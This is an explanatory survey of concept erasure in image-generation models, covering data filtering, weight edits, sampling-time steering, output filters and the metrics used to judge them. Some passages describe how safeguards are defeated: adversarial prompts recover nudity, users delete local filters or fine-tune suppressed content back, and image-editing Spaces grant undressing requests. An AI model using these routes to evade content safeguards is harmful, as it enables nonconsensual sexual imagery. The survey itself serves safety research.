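# Surgical and broad suppression of harmful content in image-generation models

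## How a text-to-image model works and what it means to remove a concept

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the web, and the models pick up whatever those collections contain. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model behind most research on this subject, learned from over 2.32 billion English image-caption pairs. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stable Diffusion's developers kept the images that the collection's makers had marked as possibly inappropriate. The resulting model can draw nudity and imitate the styles of living painters.

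Concept erasure means changing a trained image model so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style, person or kind of content, called the target. The model has hundreds of millions of weights, and most of them help draw many different things, so there is no separate entry for nudity or a particular painter that could be deleted. How much an edit affects other content depends on what the edited weights do during image generation.

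### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to avoid the computation needed to work on full-size images. The model includes an autoencoder, whose encoder shrinks an image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and whose decoder expands a latent back into an image. The rest of the process works on latents.

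During training, the developers take an image, encode it, and add a random amount of noise to the latent. A second network, the U-Net (so named for its shape: it narrows its input in stages and then widens it again), has to predict the noise. Training adjusts the weights to make this squared error small:

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the noisy latent, t is the noise level, c is the caption in numerical form, and ε_θ is the noise predicted by the U-Net, whose weights are θ.

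Generation starts from a latent of pure noise. The U-Net predicts the noise, the program subtracts some of it, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the U-Net, typically for around 50 rounds. The decoder then turns the final latent into a picture. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same seed, prompt and weights give the same picture. Researchers use this to see what an edit changed, by running the original and edited models from the same seed and comparing the pictures.

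The prompt reaches the U-Net through a text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text half of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. Each token's embedding depends on the tokens before it as well as on the token itself. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEA* that, in the prompt "a nude woman in a forest", the embeddings of "woman" and "forest" therefore also carry information about nudity. Neutralising only the word "nude" leaves that information in place.

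One more ingredient controls how closely the picture follows the words. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the caption from a random share of training examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each generation step the program asks for both predictions and combines them:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t) + α [ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, t)]

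The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes to the model's prediction. With α = 0 the prompt has no effect, with α = 1 the model uses the ordinary prompted prediction, and with α above 1 it goes past that prediction, further in the prompt's direction. Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight w, where α = 1 + w. Raising α makes the pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less (see the textbook *Generative Models*, 2026). *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) uses α = 7.5 for its image-quality tests.

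When c is "nudity", the bracketed term is the model's estimate of what nudity adds to the picture at that step. Several removal methods subtract this estimate instead of adding it, as guidance would.

### Where the words meet the image

The U-Net reads the prompt through its cross-attention layers. Take one such layer and one location in the latent. The location supplies a query vector q, computed from the image so far. Each token embedding c supplies two more vectors, a key W_k c and a value W_v c, where W_k and W_v are matrices of learned weights. The layer multiplies the query with every key to score how relevant each token is to that spot, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

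output = softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V

K and V stack the keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. Roughly, the keys determine where in the picture a word has an effect, and the values what it contributes there. For the prompt "a car on a beach", a location in the middle of the frame might give most of its weight to "car" and so receive mostly the value vector for "car".

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, text enters the U-Net only through the cross-attention key and value matrices, W_k and W_v. Editing them can therefore change what a word produces without changing the rest of the U-Net.

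Self-attention layers use the same arithmetic, but the queries, keys and values all come from the image. They relate different parts of the picture to one another and can contribute to an object that the prompt does not name. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues show this with two similar pictures of cars, generated from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car when the word "car" was in the prompt, while self-attention contributed to the car's features whether or not the word was there. This is a heatmap from one block of the network, so it is an illustration rather than strong evidence. Still, it explains why the choice of layers to edit matters so much. A model can draw a nude figure for a prompt that never mentions one, and an edit that changes only the response to particular words may not prevent this.

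### Surgical and broad

A successful edit stops prompts from producing the target and leaves the model's behavior on all other prompts unchanged. Farashah and colleagues describe these goals as being in tension, since forceful edits affect unrelated prompts while cautious ones leave ways to bring the target back. Their method retrains the text encoder until prompts about nudity become indistinguishable from matched harmless ones. When they applied this only to the words that conveyed nudity, harmless pictures scored slightly better than when they applied it to every word. But prompts written to defeat safeguards then produced nudity in 28.3% of attempts, compared with 1.2% for the version that covered every word and 93.2% for the unedited model. Papers call this percentage the attack success rate, though recovery rate is a plainer name.

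A surgical intervention is one designed to change the model's behaviour on the target and as little else as possible. Broad suppression acts on many prompts or on general image features, whether or not the prompt names the target. Most real edits fall somewhere between, and where an edit falls depends on what one counts:

- **Weights changed.** An edit can alter a few matrices or the entire U-Net.
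- **Prompts affected.** It can act only when the prompt names the target, or also on paraphrases, related subjects and prompts that mention nothing of the kind.
- **Change in unaffected images.** For prompts that have nothing to do with the target, the new picture can be nearly identical to the old one from the same seed, or quite different.

An edit that changes few weights can still change many of a model's pictures. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) removed artists' styles by changing only the matrices W_k and W_v, using a formula that gives the new matrices in under a minute. Measured by weights changed, this is about as narrow as U-Net edits get. They then generated pictures from everyday captions and compared them with the original model's using LPIPS, a score for how different two images look (0 means no difference). Although the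 edit changed the same matrices each time, the distance rose from 0.05 after removing one artist to 0.30 after a hundred and 0.44 after five hundred, by which point the pictures had largely stopped matching their captions. The word "surgical" therefore describes the change to the weights accurately, but it is rather misleading about the effect on the pictures once a hundred artists have been removed.

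### The usual measures, and what they miss

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, is the standard score for image quality. It comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). One runs a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones through Inception, an older image classifier, and records the features it computes just before it names the object. The score compares the mean m and covariance C of the generated batch's features with those of the real batch, m_w and C_w:

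FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½)

Lower is better. Erasure papers usually take the captions and the real photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

FID compares two sets of images as a whole, so it does not measure whether a given prompt still produces the same picture. In the hundred-artist edit above, FID only rose from 14.49 to 15.09. It can also improve while a model gets worse at something. When Gandikota and colleagues removed nudity with their fine-tuning method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), FID fell from 14.50 to 13.68, but an image classifier's accuracy on the edited model's pictures of ordinary objects dropped by 7%. The researchers suggest that FID may have improved because COCO lacks nudity.

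The features FID uses are another problem. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues lowered FID substantially just by matching the mix of object classes in the two batches, without improving the images. FID can also overstate a loss of quality. Schramowski and colleagues' own method steers generation away from unsafe content, and its strongest setting raised FID from 14.43 to 18.76, but about 64% of user judgements still rated its images as good as or better than the original model's. Scores are also hard to compare across papers, since Gandikota and colleagues measured 25.29 for that same setting.

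The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) put the image and the text through CLIP's two encoders and took the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is higher when they point in more similar directions. They set negative values to zero and multiplied by 2.5. Erasure papers often report the cosine times 100 instead, and unedited Stable Diffusion scores about 31 on that scale.

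This score is a poor test of whether the target is gone. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored images generated with and without the target words, for nudity and for Van Gogh's style, and found that the scores overlapped heavily. The score is also a weak test of collateral damage when the captions come from COCO, because few of them are closely related to the target, according to *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026). A model could lose a neighbour (a concept worth keeping that resembles the target) with little change in its score. Detecting that loss requires test sets built around related concepts.

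I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) is a set of test prompts. Schramowski and colleagues chose 26 keywords covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword, they searched Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images, and collected the prompts used to make the top 250 results. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. Only 1.5% of them are toxic in their wording, yet automatic classifiers labeled 39% of the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from them as inappropriate. I2P is therefore useful for checking whether removing a concept also works on prompts that never name it.

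But these prompts come from ordinary users who weren't trying to get around an edit, so a low count on I2P is weak evidence that a removal would hold up against someone who is. I2P also doesn't measure how the edit affects harmless pictures, and its creators concede that it reflects one view of what is inappropriate.

Researchers usually count with NudeNet, a detector that looks for exposed body parts. On the I2P prompts, it found them in 796 of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images, and in 134 after ESD. Liu and colleagues found that on pictures from Stable Diffusion, NudeNet was almost always right when it flagged an image (99.6% precision) but caught only 56.9% of the nude ones. On FLUX, a newer model with more realistic skin, NudeNet seems to overcount instead. On one set of prompts, it flagged 67.9% of the pictures from unedited FLUX, while a second model, trained to rate the safety of whole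 images, flagged 11.5%. Farashah and colleagues looked at pictures that NudeNet still flagged after their edit and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs.

NudeNet counts also depend on which body parts are included and on the confidence threshold. In the I2P results of *ScaleErasure* (2026), which tests a different type of image generator, 485 of the unedited model's 1,042 "nudity" detections are armpits. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses a threshold of 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for FLUX, to match earlier work on each. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to reduce false alarms. Counts from different papers can be compared only if the body parts and thresholds match. An image with no person in it also passes NudeNet.

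### Why the numbers are about Stable Diffusion 1.4

Most published experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in August 2022. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used model in erasure studies. Using the same model lets researchers compare methods, but the results do not describe current products.

Results can differ even between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that ESD removed nudity slightly better on 2.1, probably because that model's training data had already been filtered, while AEGIS's own, more robust method did worse there than on 1.4. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX differ more from 1.4 in design. They replace the U-Net with a transformer and process text and image in one joint attention operation, with no separate cross-attention layers. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models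 via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) therefore considers most existing methods not directly applicable to them. Some can be adapted, but *GEM* (2026) had to leave others out of its comparison because the methods or their available code did not work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

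## Choosing the stage: training data, weights, sampling or output

A developer can stop an image model from drawing something by removing images from the training data, editing the model's weights, changing how the finished model turns noise into a picture, or adding filters that reject prompts and pictures. The choice depends largely on who runs the model. Stable Diffusion and many other models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run them with whatever surrounding code they like.

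| Where the developer acts | What it affects | Main cost | What a user with the weights can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Everything the model would have learned from the removed images | A full training run, repeated if the problem comes to light late | Teach the content back with further training |
| Weights | Anything from one named concept to much of the model's output | Little computation, but possible damage to harmless content | Try to recover the content, with varying effort |
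| Sampling | Mainly pictures whose prompts come close to the target | Extra computation, often for every picture | Run the model without the extra step |
| Prompt and output filters | Only what the filter flags | False alarms | Delete the filter |

### Removing images before training

Filtering the training data is the broadest measure, because it also removes everything else the model could have learned from the discarded images. This happened in 2022, when OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train DALL·E 2. Its staff trained image classifiers on a few hundred examples per category, then improved them by labelling difficult cases by hand. They set the threshold to catch nearly all the harmful images, accepting many false positives. They reasoned that they could always train the model on new material later, but that removing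 something it had already learned would be much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

To see the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on the filtered data and one on all the data. The filtered copy produced less explicit and violent content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more men than women, and the filtered copy produced almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by only 6%. It suggested this happened because the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and because the classifiers may have been biased.

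The fix was to make some of the remaining images count for more. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and multiplied that image's training loss by

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of being from the unfiltered data, images like it are four times as common in that data as in the filtered data, so it gets a weight of 4. The classifier has to be fairly crude, because a powerful one would learn to reproduce the filter's decisions. With these weights, the words "man" and "woman" both came within 1% of their original frequency. Word counts are only indirect evidence about pictures, but OpenAI also found that a model fine-tuned with the weights behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where it had noticed bias. For its next model, OpenAI made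 its filters less selective, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

Stability AI retrained Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, on images that had passed an adult-content filter and released the result as version 2.0 in November 2022. The retraining took about 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). On the I2P prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 417 images with exposed body parts from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4. This compute-heavy retraining roughly halved the count, whereas fine-tuning version 1.4 had reduced it to 134.

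Actual use for explicit content seems to have fallen much further. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, searched CivitAI, a site where people share fine-tuned models and the pictures they make with them. Three explicit search terms gave at least 179,345 image results for Stable Diffusion 1.x and 128 for 2.x. Much of that gap could be because fewer people used 2.x for anything. A fairer comparison is the ratio of explicit to ordinary fine-tuned models, which was 0.49 for 1.x and 0.20 for 2.x. Filtering doesn't always work this well. Alibaba reported that it filtered all the training data for its video model Wan 2.1, yet Kamachee and colleagues found the Wan models heavily used for explicit video. Alibaba published too little about its filter for anyone to tell why.

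Users also complained that version 2.0 drew worse pictures, especially of people. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI acknowledged that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get similar results. The filter is a plausible cause, but the company had changed other things at the same time. Fortune (2022) reported an explanation from Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, that the trouble with celebrities and artists' styles came from how the new version encoded data, not from filtering out the artists. Nobody trained a second 2.0 without the filter for comparison, probably because of the cost. Users also complained about distorted bodies after Stable Diffusion 3 was released in 2024. Many again blamed filtering, but there was no comparison model to test that explanation.

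In *No Safe Dose*, a smaller controlled comparison, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image model several times and changed only the training images. They used LlavaGuard, a model that rates the safety of pictures, to sort about 8 million images into safe and unsafe, and varied the unsafe share. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, including 9,000 designed to draw out unsafe content.

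With no unsafe images in training, 16.6% of the outputs were unsafe. The figure rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe (their natural share in this collection), to 25.5% at 5%, and to 26.4% at 9.6%. The proportion of unsafe images mattered, since the same 96,000 led to more unsafe output in a training set of one million than in a set of eight million. On harmless prompts, about 1% of every model's images were unsafe.

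Filtering barely changed the FID score, which was 28.1 for the fully filtered model and 27.9 for the one trained on the natural mix. This result favors filtering, but it doesn't settle the argument about version 2.0, because the filter removed only 1.2% of the images and general scores like FID can miss damage to one kind of subject.

More surprisingly, much unsafe output remained after filtering. When Friedrich and colleagues dropped every image that any of four automatic judges had flagged, the rate only fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Switching from their main training sets of AI-generated pictures to real photographs from the web raised it to 23.1%. LlavaGuard's broad definition of unsafe includes weapons and disasters, so these rates don't measure nudity alone. Hardly any mislabelled images were left in the training set, and the researchers conclude that the model can combine parts it learned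 from safe pictures into unsafe ones. Filtering reduced nudity and sexual content the most but barely reduced hate and self-harm, perhaps because they depend more on the context of a scene than on any particular thing in it.

Later fine-tuning can erode this benefit, even when the new images are safe. When the researchers fine-tuned the cleanest model on a small set of attractive, safe pictures, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model better at drawing realistic pictures of everything. Users who want the harmful content back can also train the model on it directly, as Mostaque told critics of version 2.0, according to The Decoder.

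### Steering the sampling

Methods that act during sampling leave the weights alone and change the calculation that uses them. Safe Latent Diffusion, from Schramowski and colleagues, adds a third noise prediction to the two that classifier-free guidance already needs. It comes from a text c_s that names unwanted content, such as violence and nudity. Each step then uses

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t) + α [ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, t) − s]

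where s is a scaled copy of ε_θ(z_t, c_s, t) − ε_θ(z_t, t), the direction towards the unwanted content. The scale drops to zero in the parts of the latent where the prompt already leads well away from that content, so a harmless prompt should come through mostly unchanged. The price is an additional prediction from the U-Net at every step.

Semantic Surgery, published in October 2025, acts before the first denoising step, on the embedding of the prompt. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, start from the observation that differences between CLIP embeddings behave roughly like differences in meaning, so that "king" minus "man" lands near "queen" minus "woman". To remove a target they compute

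e′ = e − ρ (e_target − e_empty)

Here e is the embedding of the whole prompt, e_target that of the target's name, and e_empty that of an empty prompt. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, estimates whether the prompt contains the target at all:

ρ = σ((a − β) / τ)

The similarity a is the cosine between e and the direction e_target − e_empty, β is a threshold, and τ sets how abruptly the score changes around β. The sigmoid σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A prompt unrelated to the target gets a ρ near zero and is left almost unchanged. If a prompt contains the target, the subtraction covers all the tokens, because words like "woman" and "forest" pick up information from a nearby "nude".

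To suppress several targets at once, the method encodes their names as one phrase and subtracts that. Subtracting "gull" and "sparrow" separately, for example, would remove their common bird features twice. The U-Net may also draw a target that the prompt doesn't request, because of patterns it learned in training. An optional detector checks the finished image, and if it finds the target, the program repeats the generation with a stronger subtraction. Xiong and colleagues report one remaining instance of explicit content in their nudity test, with an FID of 12.2.

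The method's weak point is the similarity score, which works best when the prompt names the target. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. With "mammal" as the target, "a poodle running in the park" still produces a poodle. With "car" as the target, "a blue car next to a dog" can produce a blue dog, because the subtraction removes the car but not the colour that described it.

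HGSS, the successor to Semantic Surgery, looks up the prompt's words in WordNet, a database that records what kind of thing each word names, so it can identify a poodle as a mammal. A separate rule checks compound nouns as a whole, so that the word "bat" doesn't make "baseball bat" count as a mammal. To keep colours on the right objects, HGSS adjusts the embeddings during the early denoising steps, when the picture's layout is still forming, and ties each remaining adjective to its own noun. On SEE, a benchmark for the side effects of erasure, the score for targets that still appear under a more specific name fell from 29.54 to 10.02, and attribute leakage roughly halved.

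All these methods keep the original model intact, which Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, consider their main advantage. They argue that removal methods typically push the target towards the model's response to an empty prompt, and that this also shifts harmless concepts close to the target. Their examples come from SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to neutralise unsafe meanings. With violence removed, the image for "a chef slicing a piece of meat" has neither the knife nor the meat. In another image, a dog replaces a boy, apparently because of the colour red, which is close in meaning to blood.

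To measure the effect, Vice and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten harmless phrases close to each of the seven I2P categories. They checked how similar each phrase was to the empty prompt before and after an edit, comparing embeddings when the edit changed the text encoder and generated images when it changed the U-Net. Some phrases moved up to 32% closer to the empty prompt after the edit.

That is the largest shift, on phrases such as "gut-wrenching laughter" and "burning desire" that were chosen for being close to something unsafe, so it is weak evidence about the average prompt. SafeCLIP is also a rather blunt case, since every prompt passes through the text encoder. Part of the problem may come from swapping encoders after training. When Friedrich and colleagues trained image models from the start with SafeCLIP, unsafe output fell to 9.6%, with general quality scores nearly the same as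 with ordinary CLIP. However, those scores would not necessarily reveal when an image omits a requested object, such as a knife.

Vice and colleagues propose an alternative that works during sampling and doesn't edit the model. A detector first classifies the prompt as appropriate or inappropriate and, if inappropriate, assigns it a category. Each category has a matching safe phrase, such as "full clothing" for sexual content. The program then runs two denoising processes from the same noise, one with the original prompt and one with the safe phrase, and mixes their latents in adjustable proportions. Giving the safe phrase more weight makes the image safer but less faithful to the user's request. The detector was up to 100% accurate at spotting inappropriate prompts and up to 78% accurate at naming the category. However, the researchers used the datasets' labels instead of the detector in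 the image experiments, so the safety results don't account for the detector's mistakes.

Sampling methods can therefore be quite surgical, and they let a developer add or drop a target without changing the model's weights. But anyone who downloads the unchanged model can run it with an ordinary sampler and get the old behaviour back in full.

### Filters on prompts and pictures

Filters interfere least with the model, since they only decide whether a request reaches it or a picture reaches the user. The first Stable Diffusion shipped with a filter that converts each finished picture into a CLIP embedding, compares it with 17 fixed embeddings of sensitive concepts, and shows a black box if any similarity is above a threshold (Boykis, 2022). It blocked a picture of dolphins that Boykis had generated. The user loses one picture to a mistake like this, but the model can still draw dolphins as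 well as before.

This arrangement works well on a hosted service because the provider runs the filter on its own servers, can correct it the day a problem turns up, and gives users no way around it. However, the provider still has to want the filter to work. Kamachee and colleagues cite the case of Grok, the hosted model of Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, people used its image editor to make up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

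With a downloaded model, the filter is code on the user's own computer, and the user can delete it without any skill. Gandikota and colleagues made this point about Stable Diffusion's filter in 2023, and Kamachee and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable.

Users often don't need to disable any safeguards to make harmful images. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, also hosts Spaces, small apps that let people try a model in a web browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the watchdog group AI Forensics, tested the nine models that powered the top-ranked image-editing Spaces in June 2026. It gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person and a simple request to undress them, with no attempt to get around safeguards. Seven complied. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output, although Hugging Face's rules prohibit intimate imagery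 made without consent.

The test was small, with nine models and one request, but there is clearly demand for sexual images. Of the requests that AI Forensics monitored, 73% were sexual, and most of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. A filter could work on Spaces because they are hosted, but someone has to add it. In August AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce such images, which suggests the platform could at least look for them.

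### What open-model developers do to the weights

Some developers now build safeguards into the weights of open models, because every user needs the weights. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes this approach for FLUX.2, a family of open-weight models. The company filtered nude and pornographic images out of the training data, then ran several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress concepts that would help someone make sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. It hired another firm, Cinder, to test the models with about 3,800 prompts, and human reviewers judged the pictures. The fine-tuning reduced successful attempts by 77–98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The released models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open-weight models.

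These effects are large, and the models are much newer than those in most research papers. But the company doesn't disclose what the fine-tuning involved. It reports ratings of general image quality but no results for harmless content close to the targets, such as swimwear or medical pictures. The tests also didn't cover users who fine-tune the model themselves, though Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make that harder. Its model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, legally requires anyone using the model under its non-commercial licence to run filters or review images manually, and the company may check known deployers at random. Withholding the weights temporarily avoids the problem of users fine-tuning the model themselves. VentureBeat reported that FLUX 3 launched without downloadable weights, with open-weight versions to follow.

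Stability AI reports similar work in its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025. It filters its training data and its hosted service, and also uses fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs", small sets of additional weights that modify the model's own. If testers find that a model can produce sexual images of children, the company fine-tunes it further to remove the concepts involved before release. It says its tests, which use adult nudity as a stand-in, found no such problem in any of its models. It publishes no figures on how the safety training affects other images.

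Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video generators and found that only one, for Nvidia's Cosmos, mentioned any safeguard applied after training.

Developers can edit a model's weights after discovering a problem, without using another 150,000 GPU-hours to retrain it. Editing adds no computation to each image and leaves no separate component for the user to delete. But someone who has the weights can also train them, so Gandikota and colleagues made a strong claim when they introduced ESD and wrote that users could not circumvent it even with access to the weights. A more modest goal is to make restoring the content require data, computing power and some expertise, whereas removing a filter takes a minute. Whether edits achieve even that depends on the method and on how hard someone tries.

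Mistakes made in editing the weights are also permanent. If a filter wrongly blocks images of dolphins, the developer can change its threshold, but if an edit removes the model's ability to draw knives, everyone who downloads the model will get chefs without them. The developer therefore has to decide quite precisely what to remove and what to keep before changing any weights.

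## Specifying what to remove, what replaces it and what to keep

Before changing any weights, a developer has to choose a target list, an anchor and a retain set. The target list names the concept to remove, along with any synonyms and subtypes that should go too. The anchor is the concept the edited model should draw instead when given the target's prompt. The retain set lists the concepts or prompts on which the model must behave as it did before. These choices determine much of the edit's breadth, whichever method the developer uses.

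Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in the 2026 revision of *SELECT*, write the objective behind many erasure methods as a search for the weight change Δ that minimises

D(f_{W+Δ}(c_t), f_W(a)) + λ D(f_{W+Δ}(C_r), f_W(C_r))

Here W is the original weights, c_t the target, a the anchor and C_r the retain set. The function f is the part of the model's behaviour that a method compares, such as the predicted noise or the output of a cross-attention layer, and D measures how far two responses differ. The first term is small when the edited model responds to the target as the original model responded to the anchor. The second term grows as the edited model's responses to retained concepts drift from the original model's, and λ sets how heavily that drift counts.

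Suppose the target is "cat", the anchor is "dog" and the retain set contains "tiger" and "wolf". The edit pushes prompts for cats towards pictures of dogs, while a penalty discourages changes to tigers and wolves. The formula has no term that removes "kitten" or protects "lynx". The effect on those words depends on how much they share with the listed ones inside the model, and raising λ doesn't directly help an unlisted concept.

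Some methods depart from this pattern. ESD, for example, has no retain term, and its anchor is the model's output for an empty prompt, pushed further away from the target.

### Three targets

**A named artist's style.** The obvious target is the artist's name. For styles, *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) always redirects "a painting by" the artist to "a painting". This edit is narrow, but users can ask for a style without naming the artist. *RealEra* (2024) tests this by requesting Van Gogh as "the famous Post-Impressionist painter from the Netherlands" and Greg Rutkowski, whose fantasy art many users imitate, as "the famous Polish digital artist". A description like the second probably produces the style much less reliably, so removing the name may suppress the style more fully for a lesser-known artist than for Van Gogh.

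A developer who wants to cover descriptions of a style has to decide which ones are specific to it. To check what remains of Van Gogh's style after an edit, *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* compares pictures with labels that include "Starry Night scene", "sunflower painting", "post-impressionist art" and "countryside scene". "Starry Night scene" arguably belongs on the target list, but "countryside scene" clearly doesn't, because many other artists paint the countryside.

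Even an edit aimed at one artist's name changes pictures in other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to remove the style of the illustrator Kelly McKernan and measured how much pictures changed by LPIPS distance. Pictures in McKernan's style changed by 0.37, and those in other artists' styles by 0.21. When they removed Thomas Kinkade's style, the figures were 0.40 and 0.22.

Part of the difficulty is that a style is spread across many parts of the network. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) finds that a style is suppressed gradually as an edit covers more components. Zhang and colleagues copied 16 cross-attention units, one at a time, from an edited model into the original to measure how much each contributed to the removal. On average, the most influential unit accounted for 72% of the effect for celebrities, but only 24% for styles and 26% for objects. Within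 each category, when the effect was more dispersed across units, more of the target concept also tended to remain across different anchors, although the correlations were modest (about 0.4).

To remove a class of objects such as vehicles, the target list needs to include subtypes, because a model that no longer responds to "vehicle" can still draw a bus when prompted with "bus". Someone also has to decide whether bicycles, toy cars and horse-drawn carts count as vehicles.

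*CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025) shows that searching for nearby embeddings can return other concepts before subtypes of the target concept. In CLIP's embedding space, "dog" is closer to "cat" (a distance of 0.419) and "pig" (0.466) than to "service dog" (0.533) or "guide dog" (0.539). A cutoff wide enough to include guide dogs would also include cats and pigs.

Xue and colleagues instead wrote the lists out. For each of 50 concepts, a language model proposed 15 expressions that should disappear with the target and 15 similar concepts to keep, each with a degree of certainty. The researchers added both lists to ESD's training objective, giving more weight to the more certain entries. They then tested the edited models on entries held back from training, using a model that can interpret images to check whether each picture showed the named concept. For objects, it recognised the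 synonyms and subtypes in 26.3% of cases, down from 39.9% with ESD alone, and the concepts to keep in 79.6%, up from 69.9%. Explicit lists improved both removal and preservation, although many subtypes survived.

Choosing the anchor, the concept that replaces the erased one, is also difficult. *Differential Vector Erasure* replaces an object with its parent category if there is an obvious one, and otherwise with a clearly different member of the same category. A broad class like "vehicle" hardly has a useful parent. When Xue and colleagues ran MACE, an existing method that needs anchors, on their object classes, they often had this problem and used "sky" or "ground" instead.

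**Nudity.** The model must not draw nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so a list of explicit words is not enough. *TEA* tested two sets of harmless prompts, which its method uses to mark the safe side of a boundary, not to replace the unsafe prompts. One set substituted clothing such as robes or swimwear. The other deleted the offending word, turning "naked woman standing at the beach" into "woman standing at the beach". Removal worked with both sets, but *TEA* reports that deletion doesn't always leave a clearly safe prompt. For example, "a woman taking a bath" doesn't mention nudity but is still associated with it.

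When a method replaces the target, the wording of the anchor can make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues used SPEED, which computes the weight change directly from a formula, to redirect "nudity" and "sexual" to "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves" and "a gardener planting flowers in a public park". On the I2P prompts, NudeNet's detections fell from 647 for the original model to 15, compared with 265 for an empty anchor and 75 for "a person wearing clothes". However, FID on everyday scenes was worse with the gardener (31.55) than with the clothed person (25.77). In the same comparison with MACE, the gardener reduced detections from 80 to 33 but again worsened FID, from 9.20 to 14.28.

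For nudity, the retain set is the hardest list to write. It has to cover co-occurring concepts, the harmless things that usually appear with the target, such as people, beaches and baths. Whoever writes it must also decide how to treat classical sculpture, breastfeeding and anatomical drawings. The published tests offer little guidance. Zhang and colleagues checked their nudity edits only on everyday captions. *GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) removed violence, shooting and pornography together and used Hello Kitty as the concept to preserve. A method could pass that test and still ruin every medical illustration, or even the model's handling of the word "person".

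### How the anchor changes the damage

An empty prompt is the simplest anchor because it works for any target, so nobody has to choose an anchor for each one. A parent category, such as "dog" for a particular breed, keeps the picture closer to what the user asked for, but the original model's pictures of the parent may include the target. A close relative avoids this problem, but someone has to find one, and the user gets the wrong animal instead of a generic one.

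Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared these options on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They built NetFive, a test set of 25 concepts in five groups: dog breeds, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has one main concept and four related ones, which they chose by checking what an image classifier tended to confuse with the main concept. They generated 500 images per concept and counted how often the right label was among the classifier's top five guesses. The damage that removing concept e did to concept j is then

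Δ(e, j) = G_0(j) − G_e(j)

where G_0 and G_e are the recognition rates before and after the edit.

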